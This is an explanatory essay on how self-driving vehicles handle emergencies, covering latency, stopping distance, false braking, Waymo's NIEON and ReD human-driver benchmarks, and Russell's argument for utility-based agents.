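# Emergency responses in self-driving vehicles and the gap between perception and decision

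## What an emergency demands of an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking, using cameras and other sensors. Most driving is easy for that software because little changes from one second to the next. In an emergency, something enters the vehicle's path too close for gentle corrections to prevent a collision. In *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, Lowe and Guvenç (2021) distinguish emergency manoeuvres from ordinary obstacle avoidance by the demands on the car, since a higher speed or a more slippery road means that the software has to decide sooner and the tyres and brakes have to work much harder.

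Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. The car must complete a chain of computations before it starts to brake.

### From the sensors to the brakes

An automated vehicle must first sense its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures how fast things are approaching, and lidar times reflected laser pulses to measure the distance to thousands of points on surrounding surfaces. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that developers combine these sensors because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. The vehicle must still interpret the resulting pixels and points to recognise a pedestrian.

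Detection software groups the pixels and points that belong to one object, draws a box around them and assigns a class such as "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into a history of the object, which gives its speed and direction. The software needs several camera images to establish that a person beside a van is walking into the lane. Prediction extends the track a few seconds forward, often with more than one possibility, since the pedestrian may keep walking or may see the car and stop. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, then selects a response, such as full braking within the lane. Control converts that plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and the brakes need a moment to build up force.

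Latency is the delay between an event and the system's response to it. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the time from sensor data to planning decision on a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It averaged 522 milliseconds, of which perception took 281, planning took 119, and preparing the sensor data and locating the vehicle took the rest. Across these stages, about 369 milliseconds went on moving data between programs rather than on computation. In the slowest one per cent of cases the total exceeded 1,037 milliseconds, and none of these figures includes the brakes. He and Shi tested one vehicle and one software release, so other systems will have different delays, but slow cases matter in any system because a pedestrian may step out during one. *Toward the Right Analytical Model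 and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) accordingly lists a limit on the total delay as a separate requirement, which must hold even when every stage meets its own deadline.

Harm does not increase in proportion to delay. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests that added delay to a driving model. With up to 100 milliseconds added, the model completed more than 91% of its routes. With 200 milliseconds added, it completed 8% at best and collided in at least 83% of runs. Performance dropped sharply at about 150 milliseconds, but this is not a general limit because the tests scored whole routes rather than single emergency stops.

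### Who has to respond

Whether a person backs up this chain depends on the level of automation. SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the standard, up to Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals, and from Level 3 upwards you are not, even in the driver's seat. A Level 3 system may still prompt the person to take over. A Level 4 system does not, but it works only under set conditions, such as within one city. A Level 5 system works without such conditions.

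Everything below the boundary is driver assistance, which the driver must supervise constantly. One example is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists it under Level 0 because it gives only momentary help. If it misses the pedestrian, the driver is still responsible for seeing her. Above the boundary, SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of the automated system's job. In a driverless taxi, there may be nobody else to do it. Such taxis are now an ordinary service, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, served 14 cities according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

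The automation levels classify systems by who is responsible for the driving, and they are a poor guide to how well a system drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes supervised systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that can drive the entire way to a chosen destination while the driver must stay ready to take control immediately.

### Stopping distance and time to collision

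The distance a vehicle needs to stop has two parts, the road it covers before the brakes act and the road it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the response delay and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a firm deceleration of 7 m/s², the car travels 13.8 metres while braking. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 6.9 metres, for a total of about 21, while a delay of 1.5 seconds adds 20.8, for a total of about 35. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the car with the shorter delay stops about four metres short of her. The car with the longer delay brakes for only about four metres before hitting her at roughly 42 km/h. The formula also applies to human drivers, whose delay includes noticing the hazard and moving a foot to the pedal.

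Engineers often express urgency as time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is 25 metres from a pedestrian in its path, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. If the obstacle were instead a car moving in the same direction at 30 km/h, the gap would close at 5.6 metres per second and the time to collision would be 4.5 seconds.

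The car can't use all 1.8 seconds to react, however, because braking takes up the last 13.8 metres. It has to start braking within the first 11.2 metres, which it covers in 0.8 seconds. Sensing, detection, tracking, prediction, planning and brake build-up all have to fit into that time. The Autoware vehicle's average computing time would fit, leaving under 0.3 seconds for the brakes, but its computing would take too long in the slowest one per cent of cases.

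Time to collision also requires an object with a definite position. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E*, a paper on a Waymo collection of unusual driving scenes, that the measure is hard to apply to something like a flock of birds.

### Why the difficulty is more than speed

A faster computer would help with the 0.8 seconds, but it could not detect the pedestrian while the van hides them. Even when the pedestrian starts to emerge, only an arm and part of a coat may be visible. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) replays crashes from a German accident database in simulation and sorts them by the reason an automatic brake failed to prevent them. The reasons include late detection because of an obstruction, a trigger setting that allows braking only when it is already too late, and a wrong estimate of the road's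 grip, which causes the system to miscalculate the last moment to brake.

Tyre grip limits every manoeuvre. The maximum deceleration is about the road's friction coefficient multiplied by 9.8 m/s². Lowe and Guvenç give coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and as little as 0.05 for ice. A wet road therefore allows about the 7 m/s² used in the example. On packed snow, the same car would need 33 to 49 metres for braking alone, so it could not stop within 25 metres even if it responded instantly.

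A car that cannot brake in time might still steer around the pedestrian. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, whereas the distance needed to move sideways grows only in proportion to it. With a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², a car shifts two metres in about 0.76 seconds. That takes 10.5 metres of road at 50 km/h, not much less than braking does, but at 100 km/h it takes 21 metres against 55 for braking. These figures leave out the time the steering needs and the need to straighten up again. Braking and steering also share the same tyre grip, so a car that brakes as hard as it can has almost none left for turning. A swerve is safe only if the space beside the pedestrian is empty and will stay empty, so the system needs to know about the oncoming lane, the cyclist behind and which way the pedestrian will jump, whereas for braking it needs to know only about the pedestrian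 ahead.

Emergencies are rare, which is a particular problem for software that learns from examples. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and challenging scenes. Automatic filters kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. The scenes varied widely and included construction sites, animals and furniture on the road.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) analyzes how the rarity of safety-critical events affects training. A neural network improves by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples carries information about safety. Under a simplifying independence assumption, an estimate from ordinary driving data then has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from the same number of informative examples. If one example in a million is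 informative, noise almost completely hides the useful signal. Selecting informative examples is hard because the network needs near misses, in which a vehicle did the right thing, as well as crashes. Rarity has not kept driverless cars off the road, as Waymo's growth since 2022 shows, but it does make a long record of ordinary miles weak evidence about the next strange event.

### Missed hazards and false activations

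A system that responds to this uncertainty by braking at the slightest sign of danger risks false activations, meaning emergency braking when there is no real hazard. The driver behind has no reason to expect it. If the system waits until the evidence is certain, it brakes late, and at 50 km/h the vehicle travels another 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second it waits. For a given set of sensors and software, changing the threshold for braking reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

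*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (November 2026) describes an entry to a simulated driving competition. In its first, sensitive setting, the emergency brake triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. The simulated vehicle did not actually slow down in that test, so the 38 triggers do not count as avoided collisions. The brake also triggered in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong. Most of these false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb. When the software drew a box around a car seen at an angle, the box was wider than the car, and its corner stuck out into the planned path.

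*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) presents a backup brake that acts only after several consecutive sensor scans agree. For obstacles crossing the vehicle's path, it braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.12%. It commanded braking in 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have prevented, missing about a quarter. The designers accept these misses because they expect the main driving system to respond first to anything that stays visible for long. Even the 1.12% false-braking rate is not obviously low, because a vehicle that met a thousand harmless crossings for every dangerous one would make about eleven needless emergency stops for each real hazard.

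Needless braking can injure people. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their front-camera software could brake earlier than drivers expected. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, counts 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a following vehicle hit the Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. Driverless systems have the same problem. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) finds that hard braking by automated cars from Zoox, a robotaxi developer, contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injury. A tiny error can cause a false activation. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, software in some Paccar trucks reverted to a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left, so slow or stationary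 objects in the next lane appeared to be in the truck's own lane.

How a developer strikes the balance depends partly on what gets counted. The competition described in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* did not penalise a vehicle for being hit from behind, so its scoring favoured cautious braking. On real roads, needless stops are laborious to count because there is usually no crash to examine. For the first 10 million kilometres of the trial in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), a learned braking model ran in "shadow mode", logging when it would have braked but not applying the brakes, and specialists checked every logged event by hand.

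### Modular pipelines and end-to-end models

A modular pipeline divides the chain from sensing to control into separate stages. Engineers can test and replace each stage on its own and can usually trace a failure to one of them, but information is lost between stages. As Kapse notes, a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, so a box marked "van" would omit the pair of feet visible beneath it. An end-to-end model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Training can therefore preserve whatever detail helps the driving, but a bad decision is much harder to explain than in a pipeline. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved to this design in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current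 end-to-end systems still represent objects and maps internally, as a pipeline does, but train all the parts together towards the final plan.

To respond well to something it has never met, an automated vehicle may need only reflexes, which are programmed or learned responses that a condition triggers directly. Or it may need lookahead, which means predicting what each possible action would lead to and scoring the results against an objective, such as low collision risk. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) added lookahead to a learned driving model. They simulated junctions where another vehicle, sometimes an emergency vehicle, ran a red light. A planner that scored predicted risk took over whenever the learned model's path looked dangerous, and collisions fell by 89%. However, the simulator supplied part of the scene without sensor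 error, which would not happen on a real road. The researchers had also anticipated the situation, which was new only to the network, and had written emergency vehicles' right of way into the rules that shaped the planner's scores.

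## How attentive human drivers respond: Waymo's reference models

Engineers often judge an automated vehicle against what an attentive person would have done in its place. A reference driver model makes this comparison repeatable by simulating a human driver in the same conflict as the vehicle. Waymo has published two such models. NIEON, from 2022, waits for a time that depends on the situation, then carries out a preset manoeuvre. The Reference Driver, or ReD, from 2026, uses lookahead to choose among many possible manoeuvres.

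### Looming, evidence and surprise

Drivers seem to brake for a suddenly slowing car by intuition, without working out a distance or a speed. A car of width w at distance d takes up a visual angle of about w/d radians. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about w·v/d², which psychologists call looming. The angle divided by its growth rate equals d/v, the time to collision, so a driver could judge the urgency from the image alone.

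Looming weakens with the square of the distance, and below a certain rate people cannot see it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind ReD, uses a limit of 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide, looming passes this limit at about 63 metres when the driver is closing at 5 m/s, but only at about 28 metres when closing at 1 m/s. A driver following at a distance can therefore look straight at the car ahead and still miss the first moments of hard braking.

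In evidence accumulation models, a driver who has seen the change responds only once the evidence, added up from moment to moment, reaches a threshold. The total grows faster when the evidence is stronger, so response time depends on how fast the conflict escalates. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, which set out the framework for NIEON, notes that earlier models of this kind covered only specific situations, particularly rear-end conflicts with looming as the evidence.

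Drivers respond when a road user departs from what they expected. Looming alone cannot explain why they brake, since every oncoming car looms and drivers rarely brake for one that stays in its lane. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) therefore defines the stimulus as starting when surprising evidence first appears, and treats the response as the gradual accumulation of that evidence.

### Why no single reaction time fits

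Traffic researchers used to assign drivers standard reaction times, such as 0.7 seconds for an expected event and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. Regulators have also used fixed times. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite the UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways as an example in their Waymo study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (written in 2022 and published by SAE International in April 2026).

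A fixed response time suits a laboratory, where a sound or a brake light marks when to start timing. On the road, it is often unclear when a car edging out of a side street becomes a threat. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, fixed times also put the human response too late when a conflict develops quickly and too early when it develops slowly. In rear-end conflicts, average braking response times rise roughly in proportion to the time gap between the two cars.

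Response times are harder to model in head-on conflicts. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, studied evasive manoeuvres in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Participants typically braked or steered 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after an oncoming car suddenly steered towards their lane. Swerving early could have caused a crash if the oncoming driver had corrected the mistake and returned to the proper lane. A standard reaction time doesn't account for this risk, so it would make the participants look dangerously slow.

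The experiment varied the oncoming car's path but kept the initial time to collision the same. When the car cut across steeply, most participants escaped by steering towards the lane it had left. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. On the path in between, the car headed straight at them and most crashed. Johnson and colleagues attribute those crashes to uncertainty, because neither side offered a clear way out until it was too late. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the general pattern as stimulus, wait, response, where the length of the wait depends on the time left, the uncertainty and the escape routes.

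### NIEON: a timed response and a preset manoeuvre

NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or distracted, and Waymo's researchers say that no such person exists. It describes someone already driving, so it does not cover a person who has to take over from automation.

For each type of conflict, the researchers specify what an attentive driver would expect at first and what surprising alternative replaces it. In a rear-end conflict, the driver might first expect the car ahead to keep its speed, then realize that it is braking hard. Human annotators follow set rules to mark when the surprising evidence starts and ends in each case. The interval between the two marks is the ramp-up time. A statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving converts the ramp-up time into a response time. Sudden surprises have a short ramp-up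 time and produce a fast response. NIEON uses a single predicted response time for each case and does not represent the variation among real drivers.

The evasive manoeuvre comes from a second model, based largely on human crashes and near-crashes. Deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes just under 0.3 seconds. The braking is equally strong regardless of how much the situation requires. The researchers simulate braking in a straight line and braking while swerving left or right. In a swerve, the car steers towards a point four metres to the side and a little over one second's travel ahead, which is about 16 metres at 50 km/h. They discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb or sign.

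### The Chandler simulations

Scanlon and colleagues compared NIEON with the Waymo Driver, the company's automated driving system, in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Their counterfactual method replaces one of the people involved in a real crash with a different driver and simulates what would have followed.

The researchers requested the records of all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, vehicle data recorders and other material, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers then excluded heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and places that the company's maps did not cover, which left 72 crashes. In these crashes, they had 91 positions in which to place the Waymo Driver. It replaced the initiator, the road user whose surprising action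 started the conflict, in 52 positions and the responder in 39.

In each simulation, the Waymo Driver approached the scene in its own way and at its own speed, and the researchers timed the approach so that it met the other road user as the original driver had. The simulator reproduced sensor noise and the processing of sensor data. To model delays, the researchers assumed that every software module took its 95th-percentile running time at once, a cautious assumption because the modules would rarely all be slow together.

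In the initiator's role, the Waymo Driver avoided all 52 crashes because it did not run the light or leave the lane. In the responder's role, it avoided 20 of 39 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early for a car that might turn across its path. In three others, another vehicle hit it from behind and nothing it did could have helped. The remaining 16 became conflicts that required hard braking or steering, and the researchers ran NIEON only on these.

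| Outcome in the 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |
| Intersection collisions prevented, of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on collisions prevented, of 7 | 7 | 7 |

Scanlon and colleagues estimated the injury figures from the simulated impacts, relative to the original crashes. All six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent involved a vehicle turning left across its path. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact. The Waymo Driver reduced the injury risk more than NIEON did in all six, mainly because it responded earlier.

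The difference in prevented collisions is two crashes out of 16, all in one city, so the percentages could easily change with another sample. The injury result is somewhat stronger because it is in the same direction in each of the six cases. Both results are for old software, since the runs with the Waymo Driver come from a study the company published in 2021 and were not updated for the 2026 publication by SAE International.

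### Reaction without anticipation

NIEON starts from the position and speed that the Waymo Driver had reached when the conflict began. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to isolate the response to a conflict that already exists. The 20 crashes that the Waymo Driver avoided by slowing early or keeping its distance therefore do not count in its favour against NIEON. In the other 16, NIEON also benefits from the Waymo Driver's earlier careful driving.

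The same design would hide careless driving. Suppose an automated car passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h, where a careful person would have slowed to 30, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. With a response time of one second and NIEON's maximum braking, a driver travelling at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. The automated car beats this benchmark if it hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h. The comparison leaves out a driver travelling at 30 km/h, who would have stopped after about 12.5 metres with the same response time and braking.

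In one of the Chandler cases, the inherited speed made NIEON's estimated injury risk slightly higher than in the real crash. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. NIEON inherited the Waymo Driver's speed, which was the limit, and could not slow below the original impact speed in time. Such choices also matter outside research. When Waymo defended its vehicle's response in a 2026 collision with a child in Santa Monica, it cited a model in which an attentive driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

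### How ReD chooses a manoeuvre

Waymo developed ReD with Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* published the research in 2026. ReD is based on active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience in which living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means a departure from expectations, which include preferences. A fish expects to be in water, so it acts to stay there. The simulated driver "expects" to make progress in its lane without a collision, and these expectations form ReD's objective.

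The simulation advances in 0.2-second steps. At each step, the simulated driver receives the other vehicle's visual angle and looming and must infer its distance and speed from them. Looming too slow for a person to see counts as zero. A small error in the angle produces a larger error in the distance when the vehicle is far away, so the estimates are less certain at long range.

ReD represents this uncertainty with 75 samples of the other vehicle's state, and projects each forward with some random variation in acceleration and steering. Without limits, a few samples would always show a neighbouring car veering into the lane, and the simulated driver would keep dodging cars that were doing nothing wrong. The sampling therefore favours lawful behaviour, such as staying in lane or giving way. Once a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the samples spread over everything it could physically do.

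The simulated driver always has a plan for the next 30 steps, or six seconds. The measure that ReD minimises when it chooses a plan π is the expected free energy:

G(π) = Σ (−g_prag − g_epist)

The sum runs over the 30 steps. The pragmatic value, g_prag, is the average of ln p(o) over the predicted observations o, where p(o) expresses how strongly the driver prefers an observation. Schumann and colleagues build p(o) by multiplying separate preferences for the desired speed, gentle acceleration, gentle steering, staying in the lane, avoiding collisions and keeping a safe margin. The logarithm turns this product into a sum of penalties. The penalty is 1,000 for driving on a lane boundary or in the opposing lane, 10,000 for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, and 15,000 for leaving the road. Under the acceleration formula, braking at 7 m/s² adds a penalty of 2,450 per step. The epistemic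 value, g_epist, rewards plans that should yield informative observations, such as moving to a position with a better view.

ReD does not search for the best plan at every step. It keeps the current plan, extends it by one step and measures how far the plan has fallen short of the ideal:

ε = 30 · max ln p(o) − Σ g_prag

E(now) = E(previous step) + λ·ε

Here ε is the surprise, E is the accumulated evidence against the current plan, and λ is a constant that sets how fast evidence builds up. When E reaches 1, the simulated driver makes a new plan. It samples 100 candidates, keeps the best tenth, samples another 100 similar to those, and continues for ten rounds. The model limits the number of candidates because people under time pressure cannot consider every option. The plan must allow 0.2 seconds for the foot to move from the accelerator to the brake.

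In one of the paper's simulations, the simulated driver is following another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough evidence to abandon the current plan, and 0.2 to move the foot, so the car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds. In a more urgent run, at 25 m/s with a gap of one second, perception takes only about 0.2 seconds, and the driver brakes and steers around the other car.

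### How closely ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues tested ReD on three kinds of conflict. For rear-end conflicts, they ran 896 simulations and compared them with pooled results on human braking times and with recordings of real driving. Like human drivers, ReD responded more slowly at longer gaps and braked harder in more urgent situations. For head-on conflicts, they used the Leeds experiment, with 21 or 22 human runs for each path of the oncoming car. When the oncoming car took the steep or shallow path, ReD escaped in the same directions as the participants. When it took the path in between, ReD crashed in 82.3% of runs, and most of the participants also crashed.

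The researchers had tuned 13 settings by hand to fit those two conflicts, so the third test is more informative. It applied ReD, with the settings unchanged, to an earlier Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right on red into the participant's lane. Like the participants, ReD avoided most collisions when the other car pulled away from a standstill and often crashed when that car rolled through without stopping. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. However, ReD's response times vary less than people's. About a tenth of the participants in the harder version also crashed without any visible reaction, and ReD does not reproduce this behavior.

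Removing parts of the model one at a time showed what its match with human drivers depends on. Without evidence accumulation, ReD re-planned at every step and responded much faster than people. It avoided every collision with the car that rolled through the red light, but crashed in most of the shallow head-on conflicts because it braked to a halt before it was clear which way to steer, and could not move sideways once stopped. Without random variation in its predictions, ReD avoided all the head-on and intersection collisions. Schumann and colleagues point out that this success depends on hindsight, because a confident early swerve could cause a crash if the oncoming car returned to its lane.

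Removing the epistemic value changed almost nothing. The researchers accept that ReD would then resemble model predictive control, an established engineering method that repeatedly picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. The tests therefore support a model in which drivers weigh predicted outcomes after a delay, but give little support to active inference in particular. They also show only that a simulation that compares plans this way crashes and escapes in much the same situations as human drivers, not that the human brain does the same comparison.

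### Limits of the two benchmarks

All three tests of ReD involved a single other vehicle, which did not react to the simulated driver, and no pedestrians. Looming describes objects approaching from straight ahead, and Schumann and colleagues say that ReD would need further perceptual limits for someone stepping into the road from the side. Darkness, glare and rain are also missing. The published results therefore give no direct evidence that ReD would predict human responses in a collision with a pedestrian.

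Waymo presents ReD as a "careful and competent" driver and says that it can also model anticipation, in which case it would not need to inherit another driver's approach. ReD's preference for a safe margin favours a following distance that leaves room to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. But the three tests compared ReD with people only after a conflict had begun. Matching people can also set a low standard for machines. An automated vehicle could crash in four out of five of the middle head-on conflicts and still do as well as ReD. When the researchers let ReD consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in those conflicts fell from 82.3% to 51.6%, so part of the benchmark's weakness comes from a human limitation that a computer need not share.

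Waymo also has an interest in the result. It developed NIEON, co-developed ReD and employed four of the ReD paper's seven authors. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how the company uses NIEON to set its own acceptance criterion and identifies the test scenarios itself, from human data, its own test driving and expert knowledge. But the Chandler study started from every fatal crash in a decade and used outside reconstructions, which left little room for picking easy cases. Waymo has also released the research code for ReD under a non-commercial licence, which lets academics check how the model behaves but not how the company chose its scenarios.

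*The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), posted on the safety engineer Philip Koopman's blog within a day of the 2022 results, raises a different objection. The post welcomes NIEON as a demanding standard but says it is no surprise that a computer beats it, since computers react faster than people once they have correctly sensed and understood the scene. It argues that a safe driver must also avoid mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Its examples are a Waymo car that was confused by cones at a construction site, without crashing, and another developer's automated truck that hit a barrier. A collection of human crashes contains few such situations because people usually handle them.

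Waymo's methods partly address this. The Chandler simulations did not assume perfect perception, and the company's wider testing uses scenarios from its own vehicles' driving as well as from human crashes. But the method Kusano and colleagues describe covers conflicts that other road users initiate. A vehicle could respond to all of those faster than NIEON and still cause a crash by misreading an empty road or a row of cones.

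## Russell's argument for putting the objective in the agent

NIEON and ReD would both brake behind a car that stops suddenly, but only ReD contains a measure by which braking is better than carrying on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, regards that difference as fundamental. He argues that a reflex serves a purpose it does not contain, so the response stays the same even when it no longer serves that purpose. Russell and Norvig (1995) make this case in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, using an automated taxi as the running example.

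### Four ways to build a taxi driver

The textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. Someone outside the agent sets a performance measure to judge it. For the taxi, the measure covers safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit, some of which conflict. A footnote in the chapter says that the taxi itself doesn't have to contain the measure under these definitions.

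The crudest program would be a table that lists the right action for every possible history of sensor readings. A single camera in the 1995 example produces 50 megabytes of data a second, so nobody could build such a table. Rules compress parts of it. One rule might be that if the car in front is braking, the taxi brakes. A program made of such rules is a simple reflex agent, and a short formula describes it:

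a = π(o)

Here o is what the vehicle observes, a is its action, and π is the policy that links them. The formula has no term for the action's consequences.

The next design adds memory. Many older cars in 1995 had no central brake light, so the program sometimes had to compare two successive images to tell whether a car was braking. It also had to keep track of cars in the next lane while they were out of view. This agent uses knowledge of how traffic moves, but only to describe the present, and rules still determine the action. By that standard, an emergency brake that tracks a pedestrian and calculates the time to collision is still a reflex agent.

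A goal-based agent driving a taxi has the goal of not hitting other cars. It infers that a car with lit brake lights will slow down, predicts a collision unless the taxi brakes, and therefore brakes. Under ordinary conditions, an observer could not tell this taxi from one driven by a reflex agent. Russell and Norvig explain that the two differ because the reflex agent's designer worked out the right action beforehand and installed only the result.

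Goals divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which is too crude when safety conflicts with speed or when no action is certain to succeed. A utility-based agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the best average:

a = argmaxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a)·U(s′)

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s, leads to outcome s′. U(s′) is the utility of that outcome, and the function U is the objective, which is part of the agent. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and argmax picks the action with the largest sum.

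Suppose an object in the lane is a person with probability p and otherwise a plastic bag. The designer assigns a utility of −1,000 to hitting a person, −5 to a hard stop, because a following car may hit the taxi, and 0 to driving over a bag. If braking would certainly save the person, driving on has an expected utility of −1,000p and braking has −5, so the taxi brakes whenever p exceeds 0.5%. If the designer changes the utility of a hard stop to −50, the threshold rises to 5%. The threshold follows from the utilities assigned to the outcomes, whereas in a reflex brake engineers adjust the trigger directly to balance missed hazards against false activations.

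### Braking in the rain

Russell and Norvig use rain to show the benefit of the extra machinery. Their point can be illustrated with a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, under a rule to brake fully when the gap falls to 30 metres. On a dry road the car slows at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres and stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. Rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance to 50 metres. The rule still triggers at 30 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 30), or about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). These figures assume no latency.

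A planner predicts where the car would end up for each moment it might start braking. With the new figure of 4 m/s², it predicts a collision if it waits until 30 metres, so it starts braking at 55 metres to keep the five-metre margin. The same update changes every other behaviour that depends on the brakes, such as following distance, whereas the designer of a reflex agent would have to rewrite many rules. The textbook compares the reflex agent to a dung beetle that carries a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

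The example slightly overstates the planner's advantage. A better rule would brake when the gap falls to v²/(2a) plus five metres, where a is the deceleration estimated from a grip sensor, and it would also start braking at 55 metres in the rain. A formula can therefore replace lookahead for braking in a straight line, provided that the designer anticipated rain. The planner also depends on an accurate grip value. If its model still contains the dry-road value, it brakes at 30 metres and hits the obstacle at the same 12.6 m/s. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a taxi that learns the value by braking on a wet road and measuring how fast it slows. That helps only if the taxi has already braked on a similar surface.

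Lookahead helps more when the obstacle first comes into view at 30 metres, because the car cannot start braking any earlier. Any design that can only brake will hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. But with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car can shift two metres in one second, which takes 20 metres of road, not counting the steering delay. A planner that scores steering as well as braking would find this manoeuvre and choose it if the next lane looked clear. To match that, the rule-writer needs separate conditions for the next lane, oncoming traffic and the cyclist behind, and a way to settle conflicts between them.

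### Blinking, braking and staying in lane

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under human control, illustrates the same idea with the human blink reflex. The reflex closes the eyelids when any region of the visual field looms rapidly. It includes neither the aim of protecting the eye nor the fact that looming things tend to hit the eye, so people blink even when they want to put in eye drops.

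His next example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while it was under computer control. Russell writes that the designers' objective was clear, but that the car's policy would have implemented it incorrectly even with the braking enabled. He concludes that "no autonomous vehicle today knows that people don't like to be killed."

That sentence conflates two things a car might lack. A car may have no score that ranks a collision as worse than a hard stop, or it may have the score but not understand the reason for it. A few pages later, Russell says that a Level 4 vehicle must estimate where other road users are going, including some it may not be able to see, and then use lookahead search to find a path that optimises a combination of safety and progress. A car built that way has the score. ReD has one too, though nothing in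 it represents what a collision does to a person. The score is what matters in an emergency, because a planner uses it to compare a swerve with a stop.

A reflex can also be an excellent substitute for an objective. To keep a car in its lane, engineers may choose to minimise the sum of the squared deviations from the ideal position, J = Σ e². They work out mathematically which steering response does this, and in a simple case the answer is a correction proportional to the drift:

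δ = −k·e

The steering angle is δ, the drift is e, and k is a constant. The car contains k but not J. Under the engineers' assumptions about speed and road curvature, this reflex comes close to minimizing J with almost no computation. When those assumptions don't hold, k may be wrong, and the car has no way to derive a better value.

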